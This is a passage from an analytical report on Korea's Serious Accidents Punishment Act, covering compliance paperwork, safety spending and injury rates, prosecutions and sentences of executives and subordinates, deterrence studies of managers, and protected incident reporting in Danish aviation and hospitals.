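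| More safety training | 77.9% | If it covers the hazards of the job |
| Safety facilities | 32% | Usually |
| New or revised internal rules | 24.5% | If supervisors enforce them |
| Safety consultants | 23.1% | If the company acts on their advice |
| Legal advice | 7.1% | No |

In the forum's survey, training was more than twice as common as investment in facilities. Training is cheap, and it produces a signed attendance sheet for every worker. It also suits employers who blame accidents on the workforce, and nearly half of these companies named workers' lack of safety awareness as a cause. Training can save lives, for example by teaching people to test the air before entering a tank. It does little for workers who already know a scaffold is unsafe but have been told to meet a deadline.

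Few of the companies had paid for legal advice, which counts against the claim that the Act mainly enriched lawyers. But the survey took place within four months of the Act taking effect, when most companies had not yet had to defend themselves over a death. The share of companies that paid for advice also doesn't show how much they spent. 이데일리's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026) reported that many companies had long spent more on legal responses and compensation after accidents than on preventing them, but had recently begun to invest more in prevention, with safety budgets growing faster than research and development budgets.

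People began complaining about paperwork almost as soon as the Act took effect. Asia Economy's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* reported in March 2022 that people on building sites were describing "bulletproof documents" prepared for the boss. A safety manager said that only the paperwork headquarters demanded had increased. Another complained that inspections by headquarters, clients and several government bodies added to the burden on sites.

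By the test above, most of these documents were defence spending. Headquarters wanted them as proof that it had met its duties, and safety managers prepared them when they could have been checking the site. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks predicts this diversion of effort. However, the report relies on a few unnamed people in the Act's first weeks, when every company was writing its procedures for the first time. A system that produces a lot of paperwork at the start could still work well later.

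Companies were still complaining about paperwork three years later, when 62% of those in the employers' survey named it as their biggest difficulty in managing safety, almost twice the share that named a lack of staff and money. The federation said that specialists were preparing manuals and evidence for half-yearly reviews when they should have been on site. It had a reason to stress this, because it was lobbying for a looser law at the time, but the site managers of 2022 had described the same thing.

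Court decisions gave companies a good reason to write safety procedures and evaluation standards before buying anything. 비즈한국 lists the duties that judges cited in 29 convictions under the Act by the end of 2024. In 24 cases the company had no adequate procedure for finding and correcting hazards, and in 22 it lacked standards for evaluating its safety managers. Judges cited inadequate budgets in only six cases and the lack of a dedicated safety department in two.

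The way Korea regulates safety may also encourage paperwork. *한국 산업안전보건체계 개편을 위한 정책보고서* (전규찬, 이재화, 강태선 and colleagues, 2026) describes regulation that lists the specific steps an employer must take and judges compliance by whether the employer took them. It argues for a system based on managing risk. The Act is supposed to work that way, since it leaves each company to design a safety system for its own hazards. But a manager who doesn't know what a court will accept may produce more documents under a flexible duty than under a precise one. In the employers' 2025 survey, the most common request for amending the Act was to clarify management's duties.

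### When records prevent accidents

Large organisations also use records to prevent accidents. Suppose drivers at three warehouses each report that a forklift nearly hit someone at a blind corner. No single site manager would see a pattern, but a safety director reading all three reports could have mirrors fitted at every warehouse the company owns. Without such records, a chief executive responsible for 50 sites cannot know what is happening at most of them.

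A risk assessment can help prevent an accident if someone with authority reads it beforehand, but not if only investigators read it afterwards. If a foreman writes down that a trench needs shoring and the company sends the timber, the assessment has served its purpose by the time anyone files it. If a consultant copies the assessment from another site, it may impress a court but won't stop the trench from collapsing.

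Korean evidence for this reply is limited but in the expected direction. *중대재해처벌법 시행에 따른 안전보건경영시스템 개선방안 연구* (최, 2023) examined one builder that had linked its response to the Act with a formal safety management system, and reported more investment in prevention and a lower accident rate. The study had no comparison company, so it can't establish that the system caused these changes. Managers surveyed by 이승우 and 박현아 also gave favourable ratings to improvements in risk assessment and greater openness about safety information.

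New fines will be higher for failing to assess risks than for failing to keep a record of the assessment. From January 2027, a workplace with 50 or more employees that carries out no risk assessment faces a fine of 5 million won, rising to 10 million for a third violation, according to Asia Economy's *From August, 'Safety and Health Disclosure' Mandatory for Workplaces*. Failing to involve workers or share the results with them carries a fine of up to 5 million, and failing to keep a record up to 3 million. The rule on involving workers may matter most, because people who do the job are more likely to notice when an assessment doesn't match their workplace.

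### Whether more money meant fewer injuries

If the extra money went mainly into prevention, companies that spent more should eventually have fewer injuries. *돈 쏟았지만 성과는 제각각* (나, 2026) compares the safety reports of Korea's ten largest builders. Three of the builders can be compared on both spending and the injury rate among their contractors' workers in 2024 and 2025.

| Builder | Change in safety spending | Change in contractors' injury rate |
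|---|---|---|
| Hyundai E&C | Up 8%, to 298.5 billion won | Up 36% |
| DL E&C | Down 6%, to 95.8 billion won | Up 26% |
| IPARK Hyundai Development | Down 25%, to 50.5 billion won | Down 51% |

The builder that cut its budget most had the best result. It also nearly tripled its site inspections, from 274 to 734, which suggests that how a company spends its money matters more than how much it spends. Data from three companies over two years can't establish that, and the builders measure injuries differently. A company may also spend more because it has taken on more dangerous work, or record more injuries because its contractors have stopped hiding them. At DL E&C, deaths fell from one to none while the injury rate rose.

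Counting injuries without adjusting for the amount of work would be even worse. At Lotte, another of the ten, injuries among contractors' workers rose by 6% while the days they worked rose by 26%, so injuries per day worked fell by about 16%.

### What ESG scores can show

Kyunghyun Kim and Sungmin Seo studied ESG scores in *The impact of the Serious Accidents Punishment Act on corporate ESG*, in the *Journal of Asian Economics*. These scores rate a company's environmental, social and governance record, and investors use them to compare companies. Kim and Seo found that in industries where serious accidents are more likely, scores fell significantly after the Act, especially the environmental and social parts, according to Asia Economy's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Restricts Corporate ESG Investment*. They explain that companies had to pay for safety staff, certification and consultants,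 which left less for long-term investment.

Kim and Seo's explanation of the result implies that companies spent more on complying with the Act, not that they neglected safety. A company's overall score can fall even when its safety improves. Suppose safety counts for 10% of the score. If the safety mark rises by 20 points while cuts to other programmes lower the other marks by an average of five, the overall score falls by 2.5 points.

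For many companies, safety has little or no weight in the score. The rating company MSCI treated health and safety as a key issue for only 61 of the 426 Korean companies in one of its indexes in 2021. Other ratings use different weights, but none of them measures what a company spent on guardrails.

The fall may also have causes unrelated to budgets. A company in a dangerous industry could lose points because the Act brought its accidents more publicity, even if it had no more of them than before. Steel, cement and shipbuilding also use a lot of energy, so rising energy prices in 2022 could have squeezed their environmental programmes at about the same time. Despite the fall, accident prevention rose from fifth to second among companies' stated ESG concerns in a 2022 survey reported by KED Global. The study is better evidence of what the Act may have displaced than of whether it improved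 safety.

### Public accounts of safety spending

Better figures on spending should be available in June 2027. A disclosure rule that took effect in August 2026 requires employers with at least 500 workers and builders with more than 120 billion won of work a year to publish what they invest in safety and their accidents, including deaths among subcontracted workers (김, 2026, *500인 이상 기업·1200억 이상 건설사, 내년 6월 ‘안전보건 성적표’ 공개*).

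Researchers could then follow hundreds of companies for several years and check whether those that spend more later have fewer injuries. They couldn't measure the Act's effect this way, because it already covered every company of that size. Publication could also tempt companies to count lawyers and consultants as safety investment, so the figures will be much more useful if the labour ministry requires separate totals for equipment, site staff, training and legal costs.

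## Who was prosecuted and punished

Korean courts have convicted dozens of executives since the Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect, but they have sent very few to prison. The same trials usually also convicted site managers, safety officers or contractors, so executives have been prosecuted alongside their subordinates rather than instead of them. The heads of the largest companies seem the hardest to convict, both in Korea and in other countries with similar laws.

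### Korea's totals

Between January 2022 and June 2026, Korean trial courts ruled on 228 defendants, including companies, charged under the Act, according to court figures reported in *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’* (장, 2026). The labour ministry separately counted 85 managers, from 81 workplaces, whose sentences were final by June 2026.

| Outcome | Defendants at trial, including companies | Managers with final sentences |
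|---|---|---|
| Prison, to be served | 9 | 3 |
| Prison, suspended | 98 | 77 |
| Fine | 75 | – |
| Acquittal | 16 | – |
| Not specified | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 228 | 85 |

The published breakdown leaves out 30 of the trial defendants. Korean courts can also dismiss a charge, transfer a case or defer a sentence, which may explain some of the 30. Companies probably received most of the 75 fines, since prosecutors usually charge a company along with its head, and a company can't go to prison.

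The three managers who went to prison appear to be the heads of Hankook Steel, the ship repairer Samkang S&C and the car-parts maker Ilgwang Polymer. Asia Economy reported that Hankook's chief executive received one year, the first prison term to be finalised for the head of a main contractor. Samkang's chief executive received two years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Former Samkang S&C CEO Receives Finalized Two-Year Prison Sentence*. Financial News (2026) reported that the head of Ilgwang received three years after a trial court had given him only a suspended term. Such reversals are uncommon, as appeal courts dismissed the appeals of 35 of the 49 defendants they ruled on.

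The average company fine in the final cases was 98 million won, about 2% of the maximum. One large fine may have raised that average considerably. Samkang was fined 2 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Former Samkang S&C CEO Sentenced to Two Years in Prison in Appeal*. If the average covers 81 companies, that fine makes up a quarter of the total, and the other 80 companies were fined an average of about 74 million won. In June 2026 an appeal court raised the fine on the bakery company SPL from 100 million won to 2 billion but suspended the former chief executive's two-year prison term, according to 서울신문's *노동자 끼임 사망, 현장 책임 무겁다”…1심 1억→2심 ‘역대 최고 20억’* (2026).

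Few deaths have led to a final sentence so far. In 2025, the National Assembly Research Service reviewed all 1,252 cases under the Act and found that investigators were still working on 917 of them, according to Asia Business Daily. Larger workplaces had 500 deaths in the Act's first two years. Even if the deaths at all 81 workplaces with final sentences happened in those years, that would be about one workplace sentenced for every six deaths. The 30% chance of conviction assumed in the earlier illustration is therefore higher than the rate so far, although the pending cases will raise that rate.

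The Research Service also found that courts acquitted 10.7% of defendants, compared with 3.1% in criminal cases generally, and suspended 85.7% of prison sentences, compared with 36.5%. The difference in suspended sentences exaggerates how leniently judges treat executives, because criminal defendants in general include violent offenders and habitual thieves, while a company head usually has no criminal record, did not intend the death and has paid the family compensation. Site managers in the same trials are a better comparison, and judges suspended most of their sentences too. The high acquittal rate could mean that prosecutors brought weak cases, or that they tried to convict people whose responsibility was hard to prove. By June 2026, courts had acquitted 7% of all trial defendants, or 8% excluding the 30 whose outcome is unknown.

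In September 2026 the Supreme Court's sentencing commission considered a draft guideline for deaths under the Act. It sets a basic range of 18 months to four years and allows up to 15 years in aggravated cases, but the commission has not set a date for adopting it. The Korean sentencing guidelines of 2022 recommend eight months to two years for causing a death through negligence at work. The draft would lengthen sentences, but it might not put many more people in prison, because a judge could stay within the basic range and still suspend any sentence of three years or less.

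### Aricell, SeAH Besteel and an Incheon cargo firm

Aricell made lithium batteries in Hwaseong, south of Seoul. On 24 June 2024 a stack of them exploded, and the fire killed 23 workers, 18 of them foreign nationals. Batteries had exploded at the factory three times in late 2021 and early 2022, and another exploded two days before the fire. *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정* (최, 2026) reports that prosecutors found the company had still moved batteries made at the same time as that one into the workshop without testing them, and stacked them there in bulk.

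The trial court gave 15 years each to the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, and his son Park Joong-un, the general manager. In April 2026 an appeal court cut the terms to four years for the father and seven for the son. It overturned some of the convictions and took account of settlements with the families (Jung, 2026, *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners*). One overturned conviction concerned emergency exits. Rescuers found 21 of the dead in a second-floor work area that partitions and a temporary wall separated from its exit, but the appeal court read the regulations as requiring an exit for each building, not each floor.

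The Supreme Court upheld the sentences in October 2026 and explained for the first time whom the Act makes responsible. The responsible managing officer is whoever runs the business and has the final say over its organisation, staff and budget, whatever that person's title. A safety chief can take on the legal duties only with comparable authority, including the final decision on how to use the staff and money allotted to safety. Courts must look at how far the chief executive still instructs, approves or intervenes. The chief executive keeps the duty in any matter that the safety chief can't decide alone. Only Park met the test for responsible managing officer at Aricell.

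The Court also held that generic written rules for risk assessment did not satisfy the Act. Aricell's rules did not address the danger of lithium exploding, and the company had carried out no assessment since 2023. The appeal court had cleared Park over the lack of standards for evaluating safety managers, because prosecutors had not proved that it contributed to the deaths. Both rulings make paperwork a weaker defence and give companies more reason to deal with hazards that could kill someone.

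신하나, who leads the families' legal team, argued in *위반은 했으나 처벌은 없다?* (2026) that the appeal ruling, with its shorter sentences, in effect gave employers permission to do without safety measures. The families are considering a constitutional complaint (Lim, 2026, *Bereaved families protest Supreme Court's decision*). Four years is still longer than the heaviest final sentence for a chief executive as of March, which was three years. But one of the main arguments for prison is that an executive can't pass it on to anyone else, and the settlements weaken that argument. If a company pays the settlement and the judge then shortens the sentence, the shareholders have paid for part of the executive's reduction.

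SeAH Besteel, a steelmaker, had five deaths at its Gunsan plant after the Act took effect. Prosecutors asked for five years in prison for the former chief executive, three for the former plant manager and a fine of 550 million won for the company (김, 2026, *중대재해법 이후 ‘5명 사망’… 검찰, 세아베스틸 전 대표에 징역 5년 구형*). In November 2026 the judge gave both men the same sentence of two years in prison, suspended for three, although prosecutors had treated the chief executive as more culpable (김, 2026, *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*).

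In Incheon, a mechanic in his thirties was repairing a towing tractor for an air-cargo handling company when its wheel crushed him against the vehicle's body. In this case the court acquitted the chief executive under the Act, but gave suspended sentences to the safety manager and the crew leader under the older safety and negligence laws, according to 서울신문's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄* (2026). Critics of the Act expect outcomes like this, but the same outcome would be likely if a chief executive had set up a sound safety system and two subordinates had ignored it.

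### Safety officers and site managers

Comparing the sentences within each trial is a rough test of whether blame moved down the hierarchy. The table covers twelve cases, including the three above. Six of the others come from court judgments: 의정부지방법원 고양지원's *2022고단3254* (2023) on the builder Onyu Partners and *2022고단3255* (2023) on Geonryung Construction; 창원지방법원 마산지원's *2022고합95* (2023) on Hankook Steel and *2023고합8* (2023) on Mandeok Construction; 청주지방법원's *2023고단1464* (2024) on a company in Cheongju; and 대구지방법원 영덕지원's *2023고단226* (2024) on a builder with nine employees. The last three come from news reports: Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju's First Serious Accident Punishment Act Case*, Lee's *Factory boss jailed 2 years after worker crushed to death* (2026), and the broadcaster KNN's *무면허로 건설기계 운전하다 작업자 숨지게 한 직원*대표 유죄* (2026).

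| Case | Head of the business | Others convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Onyu Partners, 2023 | 18 months, suspended | Two people, 8 months each, suspended; one fined |
| Hankook Steel, 2023 | 1 year, served | Contractor's head, 6 months, suspended |
| Mandeok Construction, 2023 | 1 year, suspended | Three people, 6–10 months, suspended |
| Geonryung Construction, 2023 | 18 months, suspended | Five people, 8–12 months, suspended |
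| Cheongju company, 2024 | Fine of 30 million won | Two people, 6 and 10 months, suspended |
| Nine-employee builder, 2024 | Acquitted | Site manager, 6 months, suspended |
| Gwangju electronics maker | 8 months, suspended | Two executives, 5 and 10 months, suspended |
| Ulsan car-parts maker, 2026 | 2 years | Safety officer, 2 years |
| Busan factory, 2026 | 1 year, suspended | Driver, 1 year, served |
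| Aricell, 2026 | 4 years | General manager, 7 years; two safety staff, suspended |
| SeAH Besteel, 2026 | 2 years, suspended | Plant manager, 2 years, suspended |
| Incheon cargo firm, 2026 | Acquitted | Safety manager and crew leader, suspended |

Heads of businesses received the heaviest sentence in four cases, the same sentence as a subordinate in two, and a lighter sentence or none in six. All four cases in which the head was punished most heavily date from 2023. These twelve cases are not a random sample, and newspapers are more likely to report a verdict that seems unfair, so the pattern may not mean that courts became more lenient towards executives.

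A heavier sentence for a subordinate does not necessarily mean that executives shifted the blame. In Busan, the driver who went to prison had hit a colleague with a five-tonne machine he had no licence to operate. At Aricell, the son was the company's designated safety and health manager, but he was also the general manager, and his conviction covered more than the breaches of the Act for which his father answered. The trial court also sent three more junior staff to prison, but the appeal court acquitted one, a production employee, and suspended the sentences of the other two, who had safety roles.

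The two cases in which the head went free are the most likely examples of blame shifting. The nine-employee builder's contract was worth 4.2 billion won, and the Act exempted projects under 5 billion won until 2024. That acquittal may therefore reflect the Act's coverage more than who was at fault, which leaves Incheon as the only possible example among the twelve.

Most of these subordinates would probably have faced trial even without the Act, because Korean law already punished negligence that caused a death at work. In the Geonryung case the court convicted six people, including the head of the company, a steel fixer and a driver. These convictions spread responsibility through the hierarchy instead of moving it up to the person who controls the budget. A steel fixer who expects to be tried alongside the chief executive may also be slower to tell investigators what went wrong.

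### Contractors

Court records give little support to the claim that large companies escape punishment by letting their contractors take the blame, at least in cases that reach trial. Hankook's chief executive went to prison, while the head of its contractor received a suspended sentence. Mandeok was fined five times as much as the other company in its case, and Onyu three times as much as the other company in its own. The head of a company that hired another firm to dismantle a mechanical car park in Seoul was held in custody before trial, although 이데일리's *서울 첫 중대재해법 사건… 1심서 징역형 집행유예* (2026) reports that he then received a suspended sentence.

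Investigators have also looked beyond main contractors to the organisations that commission the work. After toxic gas killed two workers in an Incheon manhole, police referred 20 people to prosecutors, including the former head of a public environmental corporation. Police identified a chain of subcontracting and the absence of an on-site supervisor among the causes, according to 서울신문's *‘2명 사망’ 맨홀 작업 발주처 인천환경공단 직원 등 송치* (2026). A referral is an early step and may not lead to a conviction.

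Main contractors may find it easier to contest charges under the older safety law. In *2024도5902* (대법원, 2026), a case about power station construction, the Supreme Court set aside the convictions of the main contractor and its site head but upheld those of two other companies. It sent the main contractor's case back to a lower court, which could convict the contractor again.

Companies have also tried to avoid the Act through its size limits. In *2025도15060* (2026), the defendants argued that the Act did not apply because the factory where the accident happened had fewer than 50 workers. The Supreme Court (대법원) rejected the argument. If the court had accepted it, a company could have stayed outside the Act until 2024 by dividing its workforce among small plants.

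These cases involve businesses that kept enough control of the work for prosecutors to charge them. Court records don't include any business that avoided liability under the Act by giving up control of a site, which may be the most effective way to shift blame to others.

### Small firms and large ones

Owners of small firms are easier to convict because they often gave the fatal order or were standing nearby. Jeffrey Owen, the first individual convicted of industrial manslaughter in Queensland, ran a business repairing electrical equipment. He was driving a forklift without a licence when a generator fell off it and killed a friend who was helping him. Owen received five years in prison, suspended after 18 months. According to Nicholson's review, prosecutors charged him under the offence for people who run a business, not the separate one for senior officers. His case therefore doesn't show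 whether an executive who works far from the danger can be convicted.

The other case that Queensland had completed by early 2024 was also against a small business, a car-wrecking yard with no written safety system. The court fined it A$3 million. A court also convicted a larger company, the mining contractor Mastermyne, and fined it A$7 million for a death in a roof collapse, but prosecutors charged none of its officers with industrial manslaughter, according to Neilson. Cvetkovski told Neilson that charges for exposing people to risk by breaching a safety duty were "dime a dozen", unlike charges for recklessness or manslaughter.

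The first conviction under Britain's corporate manslaughter law, which was supposed to make large organisations easier to convict, was of a geotechnical company with eight employees, in 2011. Prosecutors had also charged its managing director with manslaughter, but he was too ill to stand trial. In 2012 the manufacturer Lion Steel pleaded guilty and paid a £480,000 fine after a worker fell through a roof. None of the three directors charged alongside it was convicted. Most of the companies convicted since then have been small or medium-sized, and the law did not make it easier to convict directors.

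Korea's Act goes further by placing the duty on the top manager, but people who run large companies can still be acquitted on grounds that the owner of a ten-person firm could seldom argue. A court acquitted the chairman of the Sampyo group under the Act because, given the group's size and organisation, it could not be sure that he was in a position to carry out the duties himself. It also acquitted the former chief executive of the subsidiary, Sampyo Industrial, of safety offences because prosecutors had not shown that he ordered the unsafe work or knew about it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Court*.

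Other large organisations never reach trial. The law firm 화우 describes in *중대재해 형사사건에서 A공공기관을 변호하여 불기소처분 도출* (2024) how it persuaded prosecutors to drop charges against the head of a public body after a freight wagon killed a worker. It argued that the organisation had met its duties and that the alleged breach had not caused the death. The account is an advertisement, but it shows that good lawyers can end a case before it becomes public.

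The Hanwha Aerospace case will be the next important test in Korea. The labour authorities put the company's chief executive under criminal investigation a week after the explosion in June 2026, according to NewsTomato. They are also investigating the plant's head under the older safety law, and the police are investigating him for negligence.

Small firms could make up most of the defendants even if the law treated them fairly. If they had 80% of the deaths caused by serious breaches, one would expect them to have about 80% of the convictions. To find a bias, researchers would have to compare convictions with deaths for companies of each size, and allow for large companies taking longer to investigate. There are too few cases from Queensland and Britain to do that, but together with Sampyo they fit what lawyers would predict from the rules of proof.

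### Gibson and Blankenship

Prosecutors abroad did charge the heads of two large organisations. Tony Gibson was chief executive of Ports of Auckland when a falling container crushed Pala'amo Kalati, a stevedore, in August 2020. New Zealand law, like Australia's, requires officers to exercise due diligence. In November 2024 a court found that Gibson had failed to make sure the port had adequate systems for keeping workers away from cranes in operation and for checking what workers did in practice. The judge accepted that the head of a large company can delegate, but not that he can assume the arrangements work. The court fined Gibson NZ$130,000. The offence carries a maximum fine of NZ$300,000 and no prison term.

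In 2023 a judge dismissed the charges against the three brothers who owned Whakaari, the volcanic island where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019. They were charged as directors of the company that owned the island's tourist business rights, but prosecutors had no evidence of what each of them had done or failed to do in that role. The result gives directors more incentive to conceal what they do, because those who leave few records may be harder to convict even where the law counts ignorance as a failure.

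Such evidence was important in the prosecution of Don Blankenship, who was chief executive of the American coal company Massey Energy when an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. He followed production closely and received frequent reports from the mine. He also recorded telephone calls in his office, and prosecutors played some of the recordings to the jury. In December 2015 the jury convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules but acquitted him of more serious charges about false statements. He received the maximum of one year in prison and a US$250,000 fine.

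Some of Blankenship's subordinates received longer sentences than he did. The head of a Massey subsidiary got 42 months, the mine's security chief three years and its superintendent 21 months. The difference came mainly from the offences rather than from blame moving down. Breaking mine safety rules was a minor crime in American law, while obstructing federal officials was a serious one. The head of the subsidiary implicated Blankenship at his own plea hearing in 2013 and agreed to cooperate, but prosecutors did not call him to testify at Blankenship's trial. Their main witness from inside the company was another executive, Chris Blanchard, who testified under immunity. Prosecutors may therefore have to let a subordinate escape punishment to convict the person at the top.

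### Accidents that never became cases

Court cases don't include the accidents that the law prevented, so the comparison between large and small firms is ambiguous. Most of the defendants would be owners of small firms if the threat of prison had made the heads of large companies more careful but had no effect on small ones. The same would be true if the heads of large companies had just become better at avoiding blame. The number of deaths at larger Korean workplaces stayed flat before 2026, which makes the first explanation less likely, but that evidence comes from outside the courts.

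Trials offer slightly more evidence about specific deterrence. Hankook's lawyers told the appeal court that the company had hired safety consultants and increased its safety staff and budget since the verdict, according to Asia Economy. They were asking for a lighter sentence, so the company had a reason to make these changes and publicise them, but workers may still have benefited.

Other companies did not change in time to prevent more deaths. More workers died at SeAH Besteel after its first death under the Act. A painting company in Busan had already had two fatal accidents when it removed a safety railing to save time and a third worker fell to his death, according to 부산일보's *작업 시간 줄이려 안전난관 철거* (2026). But companies with several deaths are the most likely to end up in court and in the newspapers. To measure how often an investigation changes a company's behaviour, researchers would have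 to follow every company investigated after a first death, including those that never had another.

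## How managers respond to the threat of prosecution

Deterrence depends on what managers believe will happen to them, which is hard to learn from budgets or court records. Researchers have therefore described a hypothetical case in which a manager breaks the law to benefit the company, and asked managers how likely they would be to do the same. Their answers give some support to the idea that personal legal risk deters. But fear of prosecution may also lead managers to discourage reports of errors and near misses that could prevent accidents.

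### Experiments with invented cases

Smith, Simpson and Huang (2007), in *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing*, gave 78 American managers and business students with work experience three cases each, in which a manager fixed prices with competitors, paid a bribe or broke an emissions limit. The researchers randomly varied details such as how much the company would save and whether a supervisor had ordered the act. Respondents rated their own chance of doing the same from 0 to 10, then estimated how likely and how damaging the legal and social consequences would be. The average rating was 1.57, but 60% reported at least a 10% chance of fixing prices, 47% of breaking the emissions limit and 42% of paying the bribe.

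Respondents who saw a greater legal threat were less willing to offend, but the threat seemed to work indirectly. They also judged the act more immoral and expected more trouble from colleagues, friends and family if it became known. Once the researchers controlled for these two beliefs, the legal threat no longer reduced willingness to offend. When a supervisor had ordered the act, respondents were more willing to offend and expected milder consequences for themselves. Subordinates who feel protected by an order are a weak check on the person who gives it, which is an argument for holding that person liable.

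Paternoster and Simpson (1996) had earlier surveyed a similar group about four corporate crimes. According to Smith and colleagues, legal threats reduced willingness to commit the crimes only among people whose moral objection to them was weaker than the median. The others were unwilling whatever the penalty. If executives are like this, the threat of prison affects only some of them, and an average across all executives will understate its effect on those it influences.

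In *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (2013), Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues surveyed 161 people. Seventy worked for two large manufacturers, and the other 91 came from a wider list of people who make environmental decisions, mostly in small organisations. The survey described a manager ignoring a regulator's order and a manager releasing toxic waste into a waterway. Respondents admitted some chance of ignoring the order in about 42% of answers, compared with 18% for the release. Each one-point rise on the researchers' scale of personal legal risk lowered the odds of being willing to offend by 43%. A one-point rise on a second scale, which covered losing one's job, prospects and colleagues' respect, lowered them by 51%.

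The researchers also tried to compare penalties on the person with penalties on the company. Respondents who expected one usually expected the other, so the survey could not separate their effects well. When the researchers tested both together, neither effect was statistically significant. When they tested each separately, personal penalties had the stronger and more consistent effect, which is weak evidence in favour of executive liability.

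In this survey, being asked by a superior had no clear effect on willingness to offend once the researchers allowed for other factors, but ambition had a large effect. Among people who saw no career benefit in the offence, the predicted chance of being willing to commit it fell from 31% to 6% as the expected social and professional consequences went from mild to severe. Among those who thought the offence fairly likely to help their careers, it fell only from 47% to 30%. A company that promotes managers for meeting deadlines by any means may therefore undo much of what the law achieves.

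In the last two surveys, respondents estimated the legal penalty themselves rather than being assigned one at random. Someone who would never dump toxic waste may also assume that those who dump it get caught, so honesty could explain the fear of punishment rather than the reverse. Simpson and colleagues did randomly vary whether the company in the case had fired or reprimanded earlier offenders, and neither made a significant difference.

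Huo and Sooy, in *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations*, assigned penalties at random and used real money, although the people playing managers were Canadian students who earned about C$6 each. They divided 369 students into groups of one manager, one coworker and one investor. The rules required the manager to pass all the firm's profit to the investor, but the regulator would accept 80%. A manager who kept everything had a 50% chance of an audit and a fine. In some groups only the manager paid the fine, while in the others the coworker had to pay the same amount as well.

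| Who pays the fine | Managers who passed on all the profit | Managers who passed on 80% | Managers who kept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager only | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Manager and coworker | 9% | 71% | 20% |

Managers who faced the fine alone were more likely to follow the rule in full, although they gained nothing by doing more than the minimum. Huo and Sooy's explanation is that managers who could spare a coworker from a fine felt they had already behaved well, and so gave less thought to the investor. Similarly, a safety manager might reason that passing the inspection protects the company, and stop thinking about whether the scaffold is safe.

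Managers in the experiment paid the same fine in both versions, whereas a fine on a real company usually costs its managers little. The results therefore can't show whether adding executive liability to corporate liability would reduce outright violations. These violations were, if anything, more common when only the manager paid, though chance could explain the difference. The fall in full compliance was only just statistically significant, on a test for an effect in one direction.

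### From stated intention to conduct

As in many of the surveys in the Campbell review, respondents face none of the pressures of a real decision and may want to look honest. Smith and colleagues defend the method by citing an experiment in which people who said they would offend were also more likely to cheat. That result supports using the answers to predict who is more likely to offend, but not to measure how much a penalty changes behaviour. Suppose 10% of managers say they would skip a crane inspection to meet a deadline, but 30% would do it under real pressure. A law that halved the 10% might hardly change the 30%.

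The invented cases also describe deliberate crimes. Workplace deaths more often follow from neglect, such as an inspection that nobody scheduled, and managers can't weigh the penalty for a choice they don't notice. Pressure from above may matter more than the penalty. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (Min, Jang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers. Those whose managers did not encourage them to follow safety rules when the schedule was tight had about twice the odds of having been injured in the past year. Being injured may lead workers to judge their managers more harshly, so the pressure may not explain all of the difference.

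Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, compared what the chief executives of Australian nursing homes believed about penalties with how well the homes complied with the law. Only one of their measures of legal penalties had the expected effect, and they called the theory "a stark failure", according to Smith and colleagues. The deterrent effect was no stronger for owners, for executives who said they thought more about penalties, or where compliance cost little. A follow-up study found a deterrent effect only among managers who scored low on emotionality. The first study had looked for this difference and not found it.

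Many managers may not have penalties in mind. Simpson (1992), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies*, interviewed 59 managers and found that they generally did not think about deterrence when making ethical choices at work. When they did think about the law, they thought of offences such as embezzlement and employee theft, not crimes committed on the company's behalf. These interviews are more than 30 years old, though, and the head of a Korean construction company whose lawyers have explained the Serious Accidents Punishment Act probably thinks about prison more often than those managers did.

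Managers give high estimates when researchers ask them directly about penalties. Smith and colleagues' respondents put their chance of arrest at about 39% and rated the harm it would do them at 9.5 out of 10. An executive who neglects safety faces much lower odds, because it usually comes to light only if somebody dies, and even then most Korean cases have not yet led to a final sentence. Since managers already rate the harm near the maximum, longer sentences, such as those in Korea's draft guideline, would probably add less to the threat than more convictions would.

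van Rooij and Fine, in *How to Punish a Corporation*, go further, arguing that punishment may not deter at all until its probability passes some threshold. They add that corporate offenders often don't know how authorities enforce the law and don't recognise major cases, so governments need to publicise convictions. Publicity can also do harm if it makes enforcement look rare or unfair. Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, used invented cases to test this idea, and found that fairness and legitimacy were salient considerations for professionals.

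### Protected reports in aviation and medicine

Van Rooij and Fine also warn that more enforcement can lead to more evasion. In safety, the most damaging form of evasion may be failing to report mistakes. An air traffic controller who lets two aircraft fly too close together, or a nurse who catches a wrong dose just in time, may be the only person who knows. If reporting the mistake could lead to punishment, they have little reason to do so, and the organisation loses the chance to learn from a mistake that killed nobody.

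Denmark changed its aviation law in 2001 because air traffic controllers risked penalties for the mistakes they reported, and journalists could obtain the reports. Under the new law, a controller who reports an incident within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined for it, and revealing the reporter's identity is an offence. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to alcohol or drugs. Controllers can be punished for failing to report. In the first year, Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports, up from 15 the year before.

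Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose 65-fold in a year mostly because controllers reported a larger share of incidents. Suppose incidents fell from 2,000 a year to 1,800, while the number reported rose from 15 to 980. The danger would have fallen by a tenth, but a regulator who treated each report as a sign of failure would have punished the improvement. The increase doesn't prove that flying became safer either, since Naviair still had to act on what it learned. Nor can the increase be attributed to immunity alone, because Denmark combined it with confidentiality and a penalty for failing to report.

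Denmark applied the same principle to hospitals in 2004. Staff must report events that harmed or could have harmed a patient, and a report cannot by itself lead to discipline or prosecution. The authorities can still act on evidence from elsewhere, such as a patient's complaint. Otherwise, a doctor could gain immunity for serious misconduct by reporting it first.

### Concealed injuries in Korea

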